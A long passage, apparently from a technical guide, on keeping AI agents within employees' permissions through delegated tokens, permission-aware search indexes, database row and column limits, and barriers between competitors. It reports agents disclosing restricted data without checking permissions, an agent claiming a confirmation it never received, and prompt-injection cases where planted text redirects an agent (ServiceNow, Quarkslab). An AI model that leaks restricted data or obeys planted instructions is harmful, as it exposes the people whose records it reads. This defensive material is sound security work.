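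The contract store may also belong to an outside supplier that has its own authorisation server and no reason to trust tokens from Ana's firm. For this case, Kasselman and colleagues recommend a further exchange. The agent first obtains a signed statement about Ana from a server that the supplier trusts, then exchanges it at the supplier's authorisation server for a token to the store.

### Which of these rules are standards

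Token exchange is an IETF standard at the "Proposed Standard" level, the first on the standards track. It predates today's agents and describes a general method for any program that acts for somebody else. MCP is a published specification that its own project maintains outside the IETF. Adopting MCP is optional, but a product that claims to follow the July version has to meet its requirements.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* is still a draft, written by employees of Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta to combine existing standards without inventing a new protocol. OpenAI's guide described it in August 2026 as an individual draft. By September 9, an IETF working group had adopted it and replaced it with the group's own document, according to the IETF's record for Kasselman and colleagues. The group is working on the text, which may still change and may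 never become a standard.

McGuinness's proposal is an individual draft that expires on November 1, 2026. The advice to use task tokens comes from OpenAI, which sells agents. A buyer can therefore reasonably require a supplier to support token exchange today, but a claim to be "compliant with the IETF's agent standard" does not yet mean anything.

### When one agent asks another

The designs so far involve a single agent. Suppose Ana's assistant can't search contracts and has to ask a legal agent that is allowed to read all 10,000. The legal agent can exchange the token again. The new token still names Ana as the subject and lists the legal agent as the current actor, with the assistant nested inside as an earlier actor.

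Under the standard, the contract store must consider only Ana and the current actor when it decides on access. Earlier actors are listed only for information. Ana's limit of 200 contracts still applies after the handoff, but if the firm restricted her assistant to 6,000, the store will not apply that limit to the legal agent's search. The authorisation server would have to narrow the new token during the exchange to preserve the assistant's limit.

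All of this assumes that the agents pass a token along. If the assistant sends only a written question, the legal agent receives a request from an agent it trusts and can't tell whether Ana or Chen asked. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *EAIR*, an October paper from Microsoft Research, LMU Munich and the University of Notre Dame.

### The EAIR delegation experiment

The researchers built a simulated company in which an employee asks an assistant an ordinary planning question. The assistant can search only a public directory, so it has to ask a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security. The specialist can retrieve a full record, including four fields that the employee isn't allowed to see. The specialist then writes a reply, which the assistant uses to answer the employee.

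The employee in the experiment is a fixed piece of text that never asks for restricted data, and nobody tries to trick the agents. The same language model plays both the assistant and the specialist. Ma and colleagues ran ten models three times in each of the three domains, for a total of 90 runs. They gave the specialist a tool for questioning the agent that had delegated the work. Any question sent this way would also return the employee's authenticated identity and a list of the fields the employee may see.

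Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of the 90 runs, or 78%. Every model disclosed something at least once, though with only nine runs per model the individual rates are rough:

| Model | Runs with a disclosure, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.5 397B, Mistral Large 3 | 9 each |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.20 Reasoning, Kimi K2.6 | 8 each |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 |
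| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 |

Llama's low count may reflect failures to pass on information, including secrets, rather than caution. In one run with that model, the assistant received only a broken fragment of the specialist's reply, then told the employee that HR had confirmed a colleague's change of team, which HR had not done. The set included no models from Anthropic or Google.

Some fields leaked more often than others. In human resources, none of the 30 answers disclosed the colleague's pay, but 21 disclosed a performance rating and 21 disclosed whether the colleague was on a performance plan or watch list. Each restricted finance field, such as a sealed vendor bid, appeared in 18 to 20 of 30 answers. In security, 27 of 30 answers disclosed the status of an incident and 24 disclosed the plan for containing it.

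The pay result suggests that the models can recognize some private facts. But they seem to have judged only how sensitive the information was in general, since they had not checked what this employee was allowed to see. That kind of judgment won't protect a contract discount, which looks like ordinary business information and is secret only from some colleagues.

The specialists could have checked the employee's permissions with the question tool, but they used it in only six of the 90 runs. They asked eight questions in all, each after reading the restricted record. They asked about business matters, such as which fiscal year applied, and never about who the employee was or what the employee was allowed to see. The tool returned the employee's identity and permitted fields anyway, but no specialist used them to limit its answer.

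The tool's description mentioned only that it sends a question to the other agent, not that it could reveal anyone's permissions. A clearer description might have led some models to ask, but the omission would not explain why the specialists ignored the permissions once they had them.

The assistant provided little protection as a second check. Specialists disclosed restricted information in 73 runs, and the assistant passed it on in 70 of them. The three exceptions all came from one model in one domain. The assistant had no list of permitted fields either, so it could only have guessed that something in the reply was restricted.

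The number of disclosures found also depends on the detection method. Each restricted field contained a unique marker, and a search for exact copies of the markers found disclosures in only 32 runs. A judge model, which had to quote its evidence, found disclosures in 70, because the agents often paraphrased. For example, one restricted forecast appeared as "18% unfavorable variance". A search for revealing phrases listed in advance found 64 of the 70 and raised no false alarms, but real companies can't always compile such a list.

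Ma and colleagues deliberately made the setup vulnerable. The employee's permissions were not passed along with the request, the specialist was instructed to trust its colleague and answer completely, the record system did not restrict individual fields, and the restricted facts were relevant to the question. The 78% therefore does not estimate how often agents in real companies disclose restricted data. The experiment does show that ten fairly capable models did not establish on their own whose permissions applied in such a system.

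### Repairing the handoff

Ma and colleagues then repaired the workflow, starting from a run in which an employee called Alex asked about a project's third-quarter budget. Alex was allowed to see six fields, including the project's owner, planning window and public budget status. The assistant passed only the question to the finance specialist, which retrieved the full record and returned four fields beyond those six, including a sealed bid of $2,437,910. The assistant relayed all four to Alex.

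The repair replaces the free-form question with a form that has four required parts: the original requester, the project or person the question is about, the fields the requester may see, and the question itself. Ordinary software, not the model, fills in the requester's identity from the session and the permitted fields from the company's policy. The software also rejects any form with missing or extra parts before the specialist starts work.

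In 20 new runs, no restricted field reached the employee. All 20 answers also passed a check that the assistant had still addressed the task, but the check required only one relevant keyword. The test was small and used a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not one of the ten in the main experiment.

One of the finance runs passed without any help from the finance specialist. The assistant called the specialist three times without the required form, and the software rejected each call, even though the assistant had written the requester's identity into the text of its question. The assistant then used the public directory to report that the budget allocation was pending, name the project's owner and advise the employee to confirm the allocation before committing any money. Alex's colleagues would probably find that answer acceptable. However, the repair kept the data safe in this run by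 blocking the delegation, not by getting the specialist to give a properly limited answer.

The repair also leaves the specialist with access to the full record. The software ensures that the list of permitted fields arrives, but it relies on an instruction to get the model to respect the list. A stricter design would apply the list in the record system, so that restricted fields never enter the specialist's context. The simulated company already had such a control, which the researchers had switched off for the main experiment. This control rejects requests without a verified requester, so it also depends on the handoff carrying the employee's identity.

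### Agents that enlist more privileged agents

Even when an agent's token identifies the right employee, the agent can follow instructions planted by someone else. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni reported that ServiceNow's agents could, under default settings, find one another and share work. An employee with few permissions could leave instructions in the text of a record. When a colleague with wider permissions later asked an agent to process that record, the agent could follow those instructions and enlist a more powerful agent to read or change other records. ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation.

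That reply is easier to understand because the agents were using the roles of the colleague, who was allowed to open the records. Every permission check could therefore be correct, even though the request had in effect come from somebody else. In Ana's firm, Ben could plant an instruction in a shared contract for any agent reading it to copy the terms of other contracts into a file he can open. If Chen's agent reads that instruction, a token naming Chen will open whatever the agent may read.

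The task limit is the part of the intersection that helps here. If Chen asked the agent to summarise one contract, and the token covers only that contract, a second agent under the same limit can't open any others. The firm can also restrict which agents may call each other, so that an agent that reads text from many employees can't call one that searches the whole store.

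## Filtering document search by the employee's permissions

A token that names Ana protects Ben's contract only if the system that answers the query checks what she may read. Many agents search a separate index instead of the contract store itself. The index holds a copy of the contracts' text that software can search by meaning, and that copy has no permissions unless somebody adds them.

### How a contract becomes searchable

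An indexing program works through the store one contract at a time:

1. It splits the contract into passages, often a few paragraphs long, because whole contracts would fill the model's context.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The program saves the text and its vector in the index.

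When Ana asks her question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, and the index returns the passages with the closest vectors. The search can therefore match a question about "better prices for long commitments" to "22% off for three years", although the two share only the word "for".

Suppose each of the firm's 10,000 contracts yields 20 passages. The index then holds 200,000 passages, and Ana is allowed to read 4,000 of them, or 2%. Many systems avoid comparing her question with every vector by using a graph called HNSW, which links each passage to similar ones. A search starts at one passage, follows links towards closer matches, and keeps a shortlist of the best candidates. A longer shortlist takes more time but improves recall, the share of the true best matches that the search finds.

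None of these steps uses the access control list, which stays with the file in the contract store. Unless the program also copies the list into the index, a search will return Ben's 22% discount to anyone whose question matches it.

### Copying the access lists too

Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how the company's engineers copied document permissions into a search index for a customer. The customer wanted briefings for several groups of employees, based on highly sensitive files in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing company documents.

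The engineers gave the indexing program access only to sites an administrator had individually approved. For each document, the program retrieved from SharePoint the users and groups that could open it. SharePoint files usually inherit permissions from a folder or site, so the program had to compute the resulting list for each file. It recorded people by permanent ID, because email addresses can change, and stored the permitted users and groups next to the text. When an employee searched, the index returned only text whose list included that employee or one of their groups.

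Each passage needs its own copy of the permission list, so a contract split into 20 passages needs 20 copies. According to Microsoft, the program that copies SharePoint's permission lists into Azure AI Search must run on its own permissions, not a user's. This adds another account with wide access, which is hard to avoid if one index covers all the contracts. The firm should at least make sure that employees and agents can't send requests to the program.

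At search time, the application sends Azure AI Search its own credential and, separately, Ana's token. According to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*, the service reads her ID from the token, looks up her groups and adds the permission filter itself. If the lookup fails, the service returns an error instead of a partly filtered list. The first searches may be slower than later ones because the service hasn't cached the permissions yet.

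A developer can still forget to send Ana's token. In two preview versions from 2025, a search without it returned every document if the application's own credential was valid. Microsoft changed this in November 2025, so a search without a user token now returns only documents that are open to everyone. Employees will probably report the missing results, whereas they might never have reported extra ones.

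The copied lists are also incomplete. Microsoft says the SharePoint indexer doesn't support links that open a file to everyone in the organisation, so an employee who relies on such a link may be able to open a file but not find it through the agent. If the original list gives too many people access, the index will copy that mistake.

### Filtering after the search

The simplest way to use the copied lists is to search the whole index and then remove the passages Ana isn't allowed to read. If the search returns the ten closest passages, and relevance has nothing to do with who manages the customer, each passage has a 2% chance of being one she can read. On average, 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 passages would remain after filtering, and the chance that none would remain is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The agent would usually tell Ana it had found nothing, even if her own contracts contained a good answer.

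The search can fetch more passages to make up for those the filter removes. If the employee can read 2% of passages, fetching 10 ÷ 0.02 = 500 yields ten readable ones on average, but about 46% of searches would still end up with fewer than ten. Fetching 800 cuts that share to below 5%.

In practice, relevance often depends on who manages the customer. If Ana asks about one of her own customers, most of the closest passages probably come from contracts she may read. If she asks about a type of customer that Ben mostly handles, the share she may read could be lower than 2%.

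| Share of the closest passages that Ana may read | Readable passages in the top ten, on average | Chance of none | Passages to fetch for an average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05 | 95% | 2,000 |
| 2% | 0.2 | 82% | 500 |
| 20% | 2 | 11% | 50 |
| 60% | 6 | 0.01% | 17 |

The last column assumes that the share stays the same further down the ranking. A firm that tests its agent only on account managers' questions about their own customers could easily conclude that filtering afterwards works well, even though the agent might fail on Ana's question about discounts.

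Fetching more also slows the search. *Honeybee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a simulated company whose users could read 3.6% of the data on average. To return 100 readable results reliably, a shared index had to keep a shortlist of more than 3,000 candidates, close to what the average implies (100 ÷ 0.036 ≈ 2,800). The paper gives 1,000 as the typical upper limit on the shortlist in such databases. With that limit, Ana could expect only about 20 readable passages.

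It also matters which software applies the filter. Microsoft lists filtering after retrieval as a mistake because the application has already received the confidential text and could expose it through a bug or a log. Having the database remove the passages before it returns anything avoids this problem. In either case, the filter has to run before the text reaches the model, since the model may not follow an instruction to ignore Ben's passages. The agent also shouldn't mention how many results the filter removed, because Ana could infer that contracts with a certain company exist.

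### Filtering before or during the search

Another option is to first look up the 4,000 passages Ana may read, then compare her question with each one. This finds all the best matches among them. With vectors of 384 numbers, it takes about 1.5 million multiplications, which a modern processor can do in roughly a millisecond. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) found in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* that a plain scan was faster than an HNSW graph for groups of up to roughly 3,000 vectors.

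A firm the size of Ana's may therefore not need a special index. When an account manager searches, the system can scan every passage that person may read, and Chen's searches need no filter because he may read everything. Larger stores are more difficult. If an employee may read a tenth of five million passages, the system would have to scan 500,000 for each question, but a search of a shared index would still have to discard most of its results.

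The search can also check permissions as it moves through the graph and add only readable passages to its results. But if it moves only through readable passages, it can miss some of them, because two of Ana's passages may be connected only through Ben's. A design called ACORN reduces this problem by letting the search reach more neighbours from each passage.

Han and colleagues tested two versions of ACORN. The lighter one, ACORN-1, builds an almost ordinary graph and looks up to two links away during the search. Its recall stayed below 0.40, so it missed most of the best matches the user was allowed to read. ACORN-γ stores more links per passage, and its recall reached 0.94 to 0.97. Han and colleagues set it to store 12 times the usual number of links, but some roles could read so little that the full setting would have required 23,810 times the usual number. The results therefore partly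 reflect this lower setting, and ACORN might do better where no role has such narrow access.

### Separate indexes for each role

If Ana has her own index of only the passages she is allowed to read, her searches don't have to process any others. Separate indexes for Ana, Ben and Chen would hold 200 + 200 + 10,000 = 10,400 contracts, only 4% more than a single shared index.

Giving each role its own index takes much more storage when many roles can read the same documents, because each index needs its own copy. In Zhong and colleagues' simulated companies, one index per role took 3.5 to 7 times the memory of a shared index. One index for every combination of roles that a user held took up to 408 times as much and was only slightly faster. Han and colleagues calculated 5.3 to 15.1 times for one index per role.

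#### HoneyBee

Zhong and colleagues built HoneyBee, a system that balances search speed against memory use. It starts with one index that serves all roles, then repeatedly moves roles out of the largest index into a new one, copying any documents that both indexes need. At each step it picks the role whose move should save the most search time per unit of extra memory, and it stops when it reaches a memory limit. When an employee searches, the system looks up which indexes cover their documents, searches those, filters out anything they aren't allowed to read and merges the results.

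The main tests compared HoneyBee with a single PostgreSQL index that filters results after the search. They used one million Wikipedia passages, 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles, with recall held at 0.95. With a hierarchy of roles like a typical organisation chart and one role per user, HoneyBee was six times as fast for the top ten results and used 1.4 times the memory. For the top 100, it was 13.5 times as fast and used 1.24 times the memory.

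The benefit depended heavily on how orderly the permissions were. When Zhong and colleagues assigned documents to roles at random, HoneyBee used 1.9 times the memory but was only 1.3 times as fast. When users had up to nine roles and could read 28.5% of the data on average, the shared index was about as fast as one index per role. If a firm has made individual exceptions for years, its permissions may resemble the random assignment more than the organisation chart.

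#### Access-aware indexing

Han and colleagues divide the data more finely, into blocks of documents that exactly the same roles may read. Treating Ana, Ben and Chen as one role each, their firm has four blocks:

| Who may read the block | Contracts |
|---|---|
| Ana and Chen | 180 |
| Ben and Chen | 180 |
| Ana, Ben and Chen | 20 |
| Chen only | 9,620 |

Their system, VEDA, then copies or merges blocks. Copying the 20 shared contracts into Ana's block gives her a single block of 200 contracts, all of which she may read, and adds 0.2% to the firm's storage. Merging Ana's 180 contracts with Ben's 180 takes no extra storage, but each person's searches must then filter out the other's contracts. VEDA makes the changes that save the most search time within a storage limit. It builds graphs for large blocks and scans small ones.

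VEDA first searches the groups of passages that the employee may read in full. Suppose the tenth-closest passage found so far is at distance 0.3 from the employee's question. VEDA then briefly searches each mixed group, where the employee may read only some of the passages, and searches it more thoroughly only if it might contain a passage closer than 0.3.

The tests used 64 to 87 roles and covered one million image vectors, two million text vectors from a dataset of papers, and 212,404 text vectors from Amazon book reviews. The table shows the results for the image vectors. The recall figures are for questions unrelated to the documents the role is allowed to read, as when Ana asks about Ben's type of customer.

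| Design | Storage compared with one index | Searches per second | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared index, filtered afterwards | 1 | 24 | 0.90–0.93 |
| HoneyBee | about 1.1 | 163 | 0.90–0.93 |
| ACORN-γ | about 1 | 1,290 | 0.94–0.97 |
| ACORN-1 | about 1 | 2,118 | below 0.40 |
| VEDA | about 1.1 | 2,024 | at least 0.99 |
| One index per role | 11.4 | 5,766 | at least 0.99 |

HoneyBee was almost seven times as fast as the shared index here, close to the sixfold gain its own developers reported. So far, only VEDA's own developers have reported its larger advantage. VEDA took about 12 minutes to build its indexes, compared with 79 minutes for HoneyBee. EffVEDA, a simplified version of VEDA, took 39 seconds and searched nearly as fast as the full version. Both papers used generated permissions, so neither shows how much a real company would gain.

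Few employees would notice the difference in speed. At 24 searches per second, one search takes about 41 milliseconds, compared with half a millisecond for VEDA, and the model may then need several seconds to write its answer. With the two million text vectors, the shared index ran fewer than five searches per second, which is slow enough to matter if an agent searches 30 times for one task or thousands of employees use it at once. The gaps in recall can affect even a single question, because Ana may get a worse answer without knowing it if the search misses a passage, although the miss discloses nothing.

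For people with several roles, Han and colleagues kept an additional index of all the data and searched it whenever someone could read more than 80% of the data. This suits employees with broad access, such as Chen, but it roughly doubles the storage.

### Asking the source system

The firm can also skip the copied index and have the agent's software send each query, with the employee's identity, to the system that holds the files. Microsoft recommends this for SharePoint when a company needs the full permission model and sensitivity labels (marks such as "confidential" that other software can act on). SharePoint then applies each document's permissions, which Microsoft says requires no extra configuration.

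This design needs no extra storage and avoids the delay in copying permissions. But every question has to wait for the source system, and the results can be only as good as that system's search. If the contracts are in SharePoint and the customer emails are in another product, the agent has to query both and combine two rankings that may not be comparable. If either system is down, part of the answer will be missing. An old contract store may offer only keyword search, which could miss "22% off for three years" when Ana asks about better prices for long commitments.

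A firm can combine the two approaches by searching its own index with the copied permissions and then checking in the contract store whether Ana may still open the ten passages the search returned. Each search needs at most ten permission checks, and the model receives only the passages that pass. This works only if the store can complete the checks quickly.

### When permissions change

A permission list copied into the search index shows who could open a file when the indexing program last read it. If a customer is reassigned from Ana to Ben at noon and the program next runs at midnight, the index applies the old permissions for 12 hours.

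How long the delay lasts depends on the kind of change. For SharePoint files in Azure AI Search, Microsoft describes these cases:

| Change | When it takes effect in the index |
|---|---|
| An employee joins or leaves a group on the file's list | At the next search, apart from any caching |
| Someone changes a file that has its own permissions | At the next successful indexing run |
| Someone changes the permissions of a folder or site, and files inherit them | After an administrator requests a refresh |

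Group changes take effect quickly because the index stores only the group's ID, and the service looks up the employee's groups when they search. If Ana moves to marketing, removing her from a sales group soon ends the access it gave her. But if a document's access list names her individually, removing her name doesn't affect her searches until the indexing program updates the index.

A firm could easily overlook the delay for folders. Suppose the legal department learns of a planned acquisition and restricts the folder with the target company's contracts. SharePoint blocks everyone else immediately, but the index continues to use the old permissions. An administrator who knows about the problem can refresh the permissions for all the files without indexing their text again, as Microsoft has explained for another type of storage. Even the automatic update for individual files only arrived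 in May 2026, with a preview version. Earlier versions read a file's permissions only once unless someone requested a new copy.

Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, had similar delays. Its connectors, which bring in data from other systems, used to update permissions only during a full pass over the data, according to the Microsoft roadmap entry *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025). For most connectors, this happened once a day by default. If someone loses access at a random moment, a daily update leaves the old permission in place for 12 hours on average. Microsoft has since launched more frequent updates.

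Deleted files can also remain searchable for a while. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) deleted files from a test SharePoint site and kept asking Copilot the same question until its answer changed. Copilot continued to use the deleted content for between 42 seconds and about three minutes, depending on the test. It sometimes included a broken link to the source.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues also describe a more worrying case, in which an employee shares a confidential file by mistake and withdraws access before anyone opens it. Nobody would have seen the file without an index, but Copilot might already have copied the text into its index and could use it in an answer. The timings in the paper come from deleted content, so they don't show how long Copilot kept using a withdrawn permission, and the paper describes the product as it was in 2024. RoyChowdhury and colleagues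 attribute the problem to a trade-off that still exists, since searching a prepared copy is faster than checking every document again for each question.

The index designs differ in how they handle a withdrawn permission. HoneyBee filters its results at the end of every search, so an updated permission table takes effect before the system rearranges its indexes. VEDA doesn't need to filter a group of documents that the employee may read in full. If Ana loses access to a contract in such a group, the system has to remove the contract or start filtering the group before her next search. Han and colleagues outline a way to do this without rebuilding everything, but did not test it.

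In the SharePoint project, the indexing program ran on a regular schedule, and the customer accepted a limited delay before permission changes reached the index. Microsoft suggests running it more often for sensitive files and having SharePoint send automatic notices that trigger an update when permissions change. A notice can get lost, so the firm would still need the scheduled runs. A final check with the source system is safer for a contract folder that might suddenly become confidential, because it detects a withdrawn permission however old the index is.

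## Limiting which database rows and contract fields an agent can read

Ana can read either all of a contract file or none of it. Much of what she asks about is also stored in databases, as customer records, invoices and lists of contract terms, and a database can restrict access to individual rows and columns. In a table with one row per contract, row limits can stop Ana from seeing the contracts of Ben's customers, and column limits can stop the support team from seeing anyone's discount.

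### Row-level security

Row-level security attaches a condition to a table, and the database returns only the rows that meet it. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, a chapter in the manual of a widely used open-source database, includes a policy that limits account managers to their own accounts. Adapted to Ana's firm, where a contract can have more than one manager, it could look like this:

```sql
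ALTER TABLE contracts ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_customers ON contracts
    FOR SELECT TO sales
    USING (current_user::text = ANY (managers));
```

The first command turns the feature on. The second lets members of the sales role read a contract only if their database account name is in that contract's list of managers. PostgreSQL checks this before it applies the query's own filters, so a search for discounts above 20% covers only Ana's 200 contracts, however the agent words the query. Chen needs a separate policy for the legal role, because the database returns rows only to users covered by a policy.

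Ana gets no error message about the rows she can't see. If she asks for the total value of the firm's contracts, the database adds up only her 200, and the agent may present the result as the firm's total. The tool should include a note to the model that the results cover only the requester's customers.

Whether the policy works also depends on the account the agent connects through. PostgreSQL exempts superusers, accounts with a bypass attribute and, by default, the table's owner. A developer who connects the agent through the account that created the tables will probably bypass the policy without noticing. An administrator can extend the policy to owners, but not to superusers. If the agent connects through its own ordinary account, "current_user" returns that account, not Ana's, so she gets no rows.

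Delegated tokens can identify the employee to the database, as in the design in Oracle A-Team's *End to End Identity Propagation for Oracle Database Tools MCP Server*. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview* describes an alternative that needs only one database account for all employees. A view is a stored query that other queries can use like a table. The application supplies the employee's ID separately from the agent's query, and the view returns only that employee's rows. The agent's account can read the view but not the table underneath. The view can also leave out columns, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of parameterized secure views in Cloud SQL*. The application has to take the ID from the employee's sign-in, because if the model could set the ID, the agent could read another employee's rows.

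Row policies can leak a little information when an agent can also add records. PostgreSQL doesn't apply these policies when it checks for duplicates, so if Ana's agent tries to add a customer number that one of Ben's customers already has, the error reveals that the customer exists.

### Column permissions and masking

The support team needs the renewal date of every contract but not the discounts, so limiting rows doesn't help. An administrator can grant the team access to only certain columns. In PostgreSQL, a query for all columns then fails, but a query that names only permitted columns works. The agent's instructions should list those columns so that the model doesn't try to query the others.

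Masking leaves the column visible but hides its values. A marker such as "restricted" is a safer mask than a blank, because an agent could misread an empty discount field as "no discount" and tell a customer so.

Some employees need to use a value without seeing it. Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*, propose four settings for a column:

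| Setting | What a query may do with the discount column |
|---|---|
| Public | Anything |
| Condition-only | Filter by it, as in "customers with more than 20% off" |
| Aggregate-only | Count, add up or average it |
| Hidden | Nothing |

Letting an agent average a confidential field or filter by it, without reading it directly, protects the field less than it seems to. If an average discount covers only one contract, it reveals that contract's discount. An agent that can filter by discount can check whether a customer gets more than 50% off, then, if not, more than 25%, and so on. Seven such checks are enough to find any whole percentage from 0 to 100.

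### Two ways to give an agent a database

A developer could give Ana's agent a tool that runs any query the model writes, using an account that can read every table. The tool is quick to build and can answer questions nobody planned for, but it can also return Ben's 22% discount in one query, with only the model's judgement to prevent this.

The developer could add Ana's permissions to the prompt. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models follow such permissions. They took three existing collections of questions about 53 databases, invented plausible job roles for each database, and told the model which columns and operations the role could use. The model had to write a permitted query or refuse. The table shows the percentage of all cases in which the model broke the rules, with the easiest collection on the left.

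| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 2.1 | 8.8 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 | 21.2 | 35.3 |
| Snowflake-R1-7B, specialised in database queries | 48.7 | 65.1 | 82.0 |

Some of these cases would not have disclosed restricted data, because Fei and colleagues also count a violation when the model should have refused but wrote a query that used only permitted columns. With GPT-5-mini on BIRD, about 69 of the 194 violations used a real column that the role could not access. That is 4.5% of the 1,534 questions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but even a 1% rate would be too high for an agent that runs thousands of queries a day.

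Of the five models tested with the forbidden columns left out of the prompt, four used those columns less often, but GPT-5-mini's uses rose from 69 to 144 because it guessed the names of columns it hadn't been shown. Fei and colleagues conclude that the database itself should enforce the permissions. A forbidden query then fails, which inconveniences Ana but discloses nothing.

Software can also prevent the model from writing a forbidden query. When Miyamoto and colleagues only described their four column settings in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 violated them in 18% to 20% of queries. They then built a system that removes forbidden column names from the model's options each time it is about to write a column name. Three open models broke no rules with this system, and the token count stayed within about 10% of ordinary prompting.

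The best of those models produced a permitted, working query for 89% of questions in one test, compared with 58% for the prompted Opus. However, a working query may not answer the question asked. A larger model using the system matched the reference result in only 48% of the answerable cases in the same test, and 18% in a harder one. The system also handles only basic queries and needs access to the model's internal probabilities, which firms that rent a commercial model usually don't have.

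The developer could instead build a tool that takes a customer number and returns that customer's terms. Before reading anything, the tool's code looks up who is signed in and checks whether that person manages the customer. If the model is working for Ana and passes the number of Ben's customer, the tool returns an error. Without this check, even a narrow tool can open every record.

### The Quarkslab demonstration

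In February 2026 the security company Quarkslab demonstrated a data leak in a small medical assistant it had built to let patients ask about their own records. The model, Claude 3 Haiku, had a tool that took a patient number and returned that patient's history. The tool never checked whether the number belonged to the patient who had signed in. The tester signed in as one patient, asked for another's history and got it.

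Quarkslab then added a sentence to the model's instructions, telling it to access only the signed-in patient's records. The model now refused the direct request. But when the tester uploaded a research document containing a hidden prompt injection, the model called the tool with the other patient's number and printed the record.

To fix the problem, Quarkslab returned to the weaker instructions and changed the tool so that it checked the requested number against the signed-in session. After this change, the same document no longer worked.

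Quarkslab built this single application to be vulnerable and used a model from 2024, so the example can't show how often a current model would follow instructions in such a document. But the fix doesn't depend on the model. A malicious document can at most cause the model to request a record, and the tool blocks that request, just as it would block one the model made by mistake.

Quarkslab also gives a shorter fix, which removes the patient number from the tool's inputs and always uses the one from the session. Google's Toolbox software can similarly replace a value in a tool call with one from the user's verified sign-in token. This works for a patient with one record. Ana has 200 contracts, so the model must still specify the customer, and the code must check that she is allowed to access that customer's data.

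Narrow tools make an agent less flexible. If Ana asks which of her customers renew this quarter and have paid late twice, someone may have to build a tool for that first. A firm can write checked tools for common tasks and let the model write its own queries for the rest, as long as those queries run against a view that contains only the requester's rows.

### When the secret is one clause

Column permissions can restrict access to a discount when a database table stores it in a separate column. In a contract, the discount may be in a single clause, with a price schedule at the back and a later amendment that changes both. Column permissions can't apply to that clause until someone separates it from the rest of the contract.

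One solution is to have a program, often a language model, read each contract and copy the renewal date, delivery address, discount and liability cap into a table. The support team's agent can read the renewal date and delivery address columns but can't read the other two or open the original files. Somebody has to run the extraction again whenever a contract is amended.

Extraction errors tend not to disclose confidential terms. If the program misses a renewal date, support finds an empty field and asks a colleague. An error discloses the discount only if the program copies it into a field the agent is permitted to read. Strict formats make that difficult, because a date column can't hold a sentence about 22% off. A free-text "notes" column could, so the firm should not let the agent read such columns.

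Alternatively, software can remove the secret clauses and keep the rest of the contract. A redacted copy is better for unforeseen questions about wording, but the agent can still read any secret terms the software misses. If the software missed a discount in 1% of the firm's 10,000 contracts, the agent could still read discounts in 100 of them.

An agent can sometimes work out a removed number from other data. If a contract lists a standard price of $100 and an agreed price of $78, the agent can calculate the 22% discount even after the software removes the discount clause. Fei and colleagues give the example of working out a salary from hourly pay and hours worked, and note that ordinary role permissions don't cover such cases. The software could remove all prices, but then the agent couldn't check an invoice against the contract. Lahjouji and Colaco describe this as a general limit of redaction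 and similar methods, because a change strong enough to protect the data may also make it useless for the task.

To answer Ana's question about discounts, the firm could let her agent read a table without customer names that gives only a range of discounts for each size of customer. She would learn that similar customers get 15% to 25% off, which is probably enough for her renewal. But if only one customer of that size has signed for three years, she may be able to guess whose terms she is reading.

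### Barriers between competing customers

Some restrictions depend on what an employee has already read. Suppose the firm serves two competing supermarkets and promises both that nobody who knows one's contract terms will see the other's. An employee could read either supermarket's terms but not both, so a fixed list of permissions doesn't express the promise well.

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) presents a model for this situation, designed for financial analysts who advise competing companies. In Britain, Stock Exchange rules with the force of law already required such barriers.

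The model groups files by company, and companies by the market they compete in. A person may open a file if they have already opened one from the same company, or if they have opened none from its competitors. Ana may start with either supermarket, but once she opens a file from supermarket A, the system blocks her from opening any from supermarket B. She may still open a bank's files, because the bank competes with neither supermarket.

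The system therefore has to record what each person has read. Brewer and Nash count anything a program reads for a person as read by that person. With a separate record for each agent, Ana could read about supermarket A through one agent and supermarket B through another. If everybody shared an agent with a single record, Ana's question about supermarket A would stop Ben from using the agent for supermarket B.

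Ana is free to choose either supermarket, but one broad search could return a passage from supermarket A's contract and bar her from supermarket B before she has chosen. The firm can prevent this by excluding both supermarkets from her searches until she picks one.

Information can also get around the barrier through a third company. Suppose Ana works for supermarket A and a bank, while Ben works for supermarket B and the same bank. If Ana's agent mentions supermarket A's payment terms in a briefing and saves the briefing in the bank's folder, Ben can read them. Brewer and Nash's rule prevents this by letting a person write to a company's files only if that person can't read any other company's confidential files.

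Taken literally, this rule would stop Ana from updating any customer's records, because she can read many customers' records. A looser version applies the rule to each agent task separately. If the agent has opened only the bank's files during a task, it may write to the bank's folder, and it starts the next task with an empty context. Ana could still type the payment terms into the briefing herself, but her agent would not put them there by accident.

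The barriers also affect staffing. If the firm has five competing car makers as customers, it needs at least five people to serve them, and more if two people choose the same one. Chen, who may read everything, would violate the rule the first time he compared liability caps across the store. The firm would have to divide the legal department's work or tell its customers that the promise doesn't cover lawyers.

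### Working out one contract from totals

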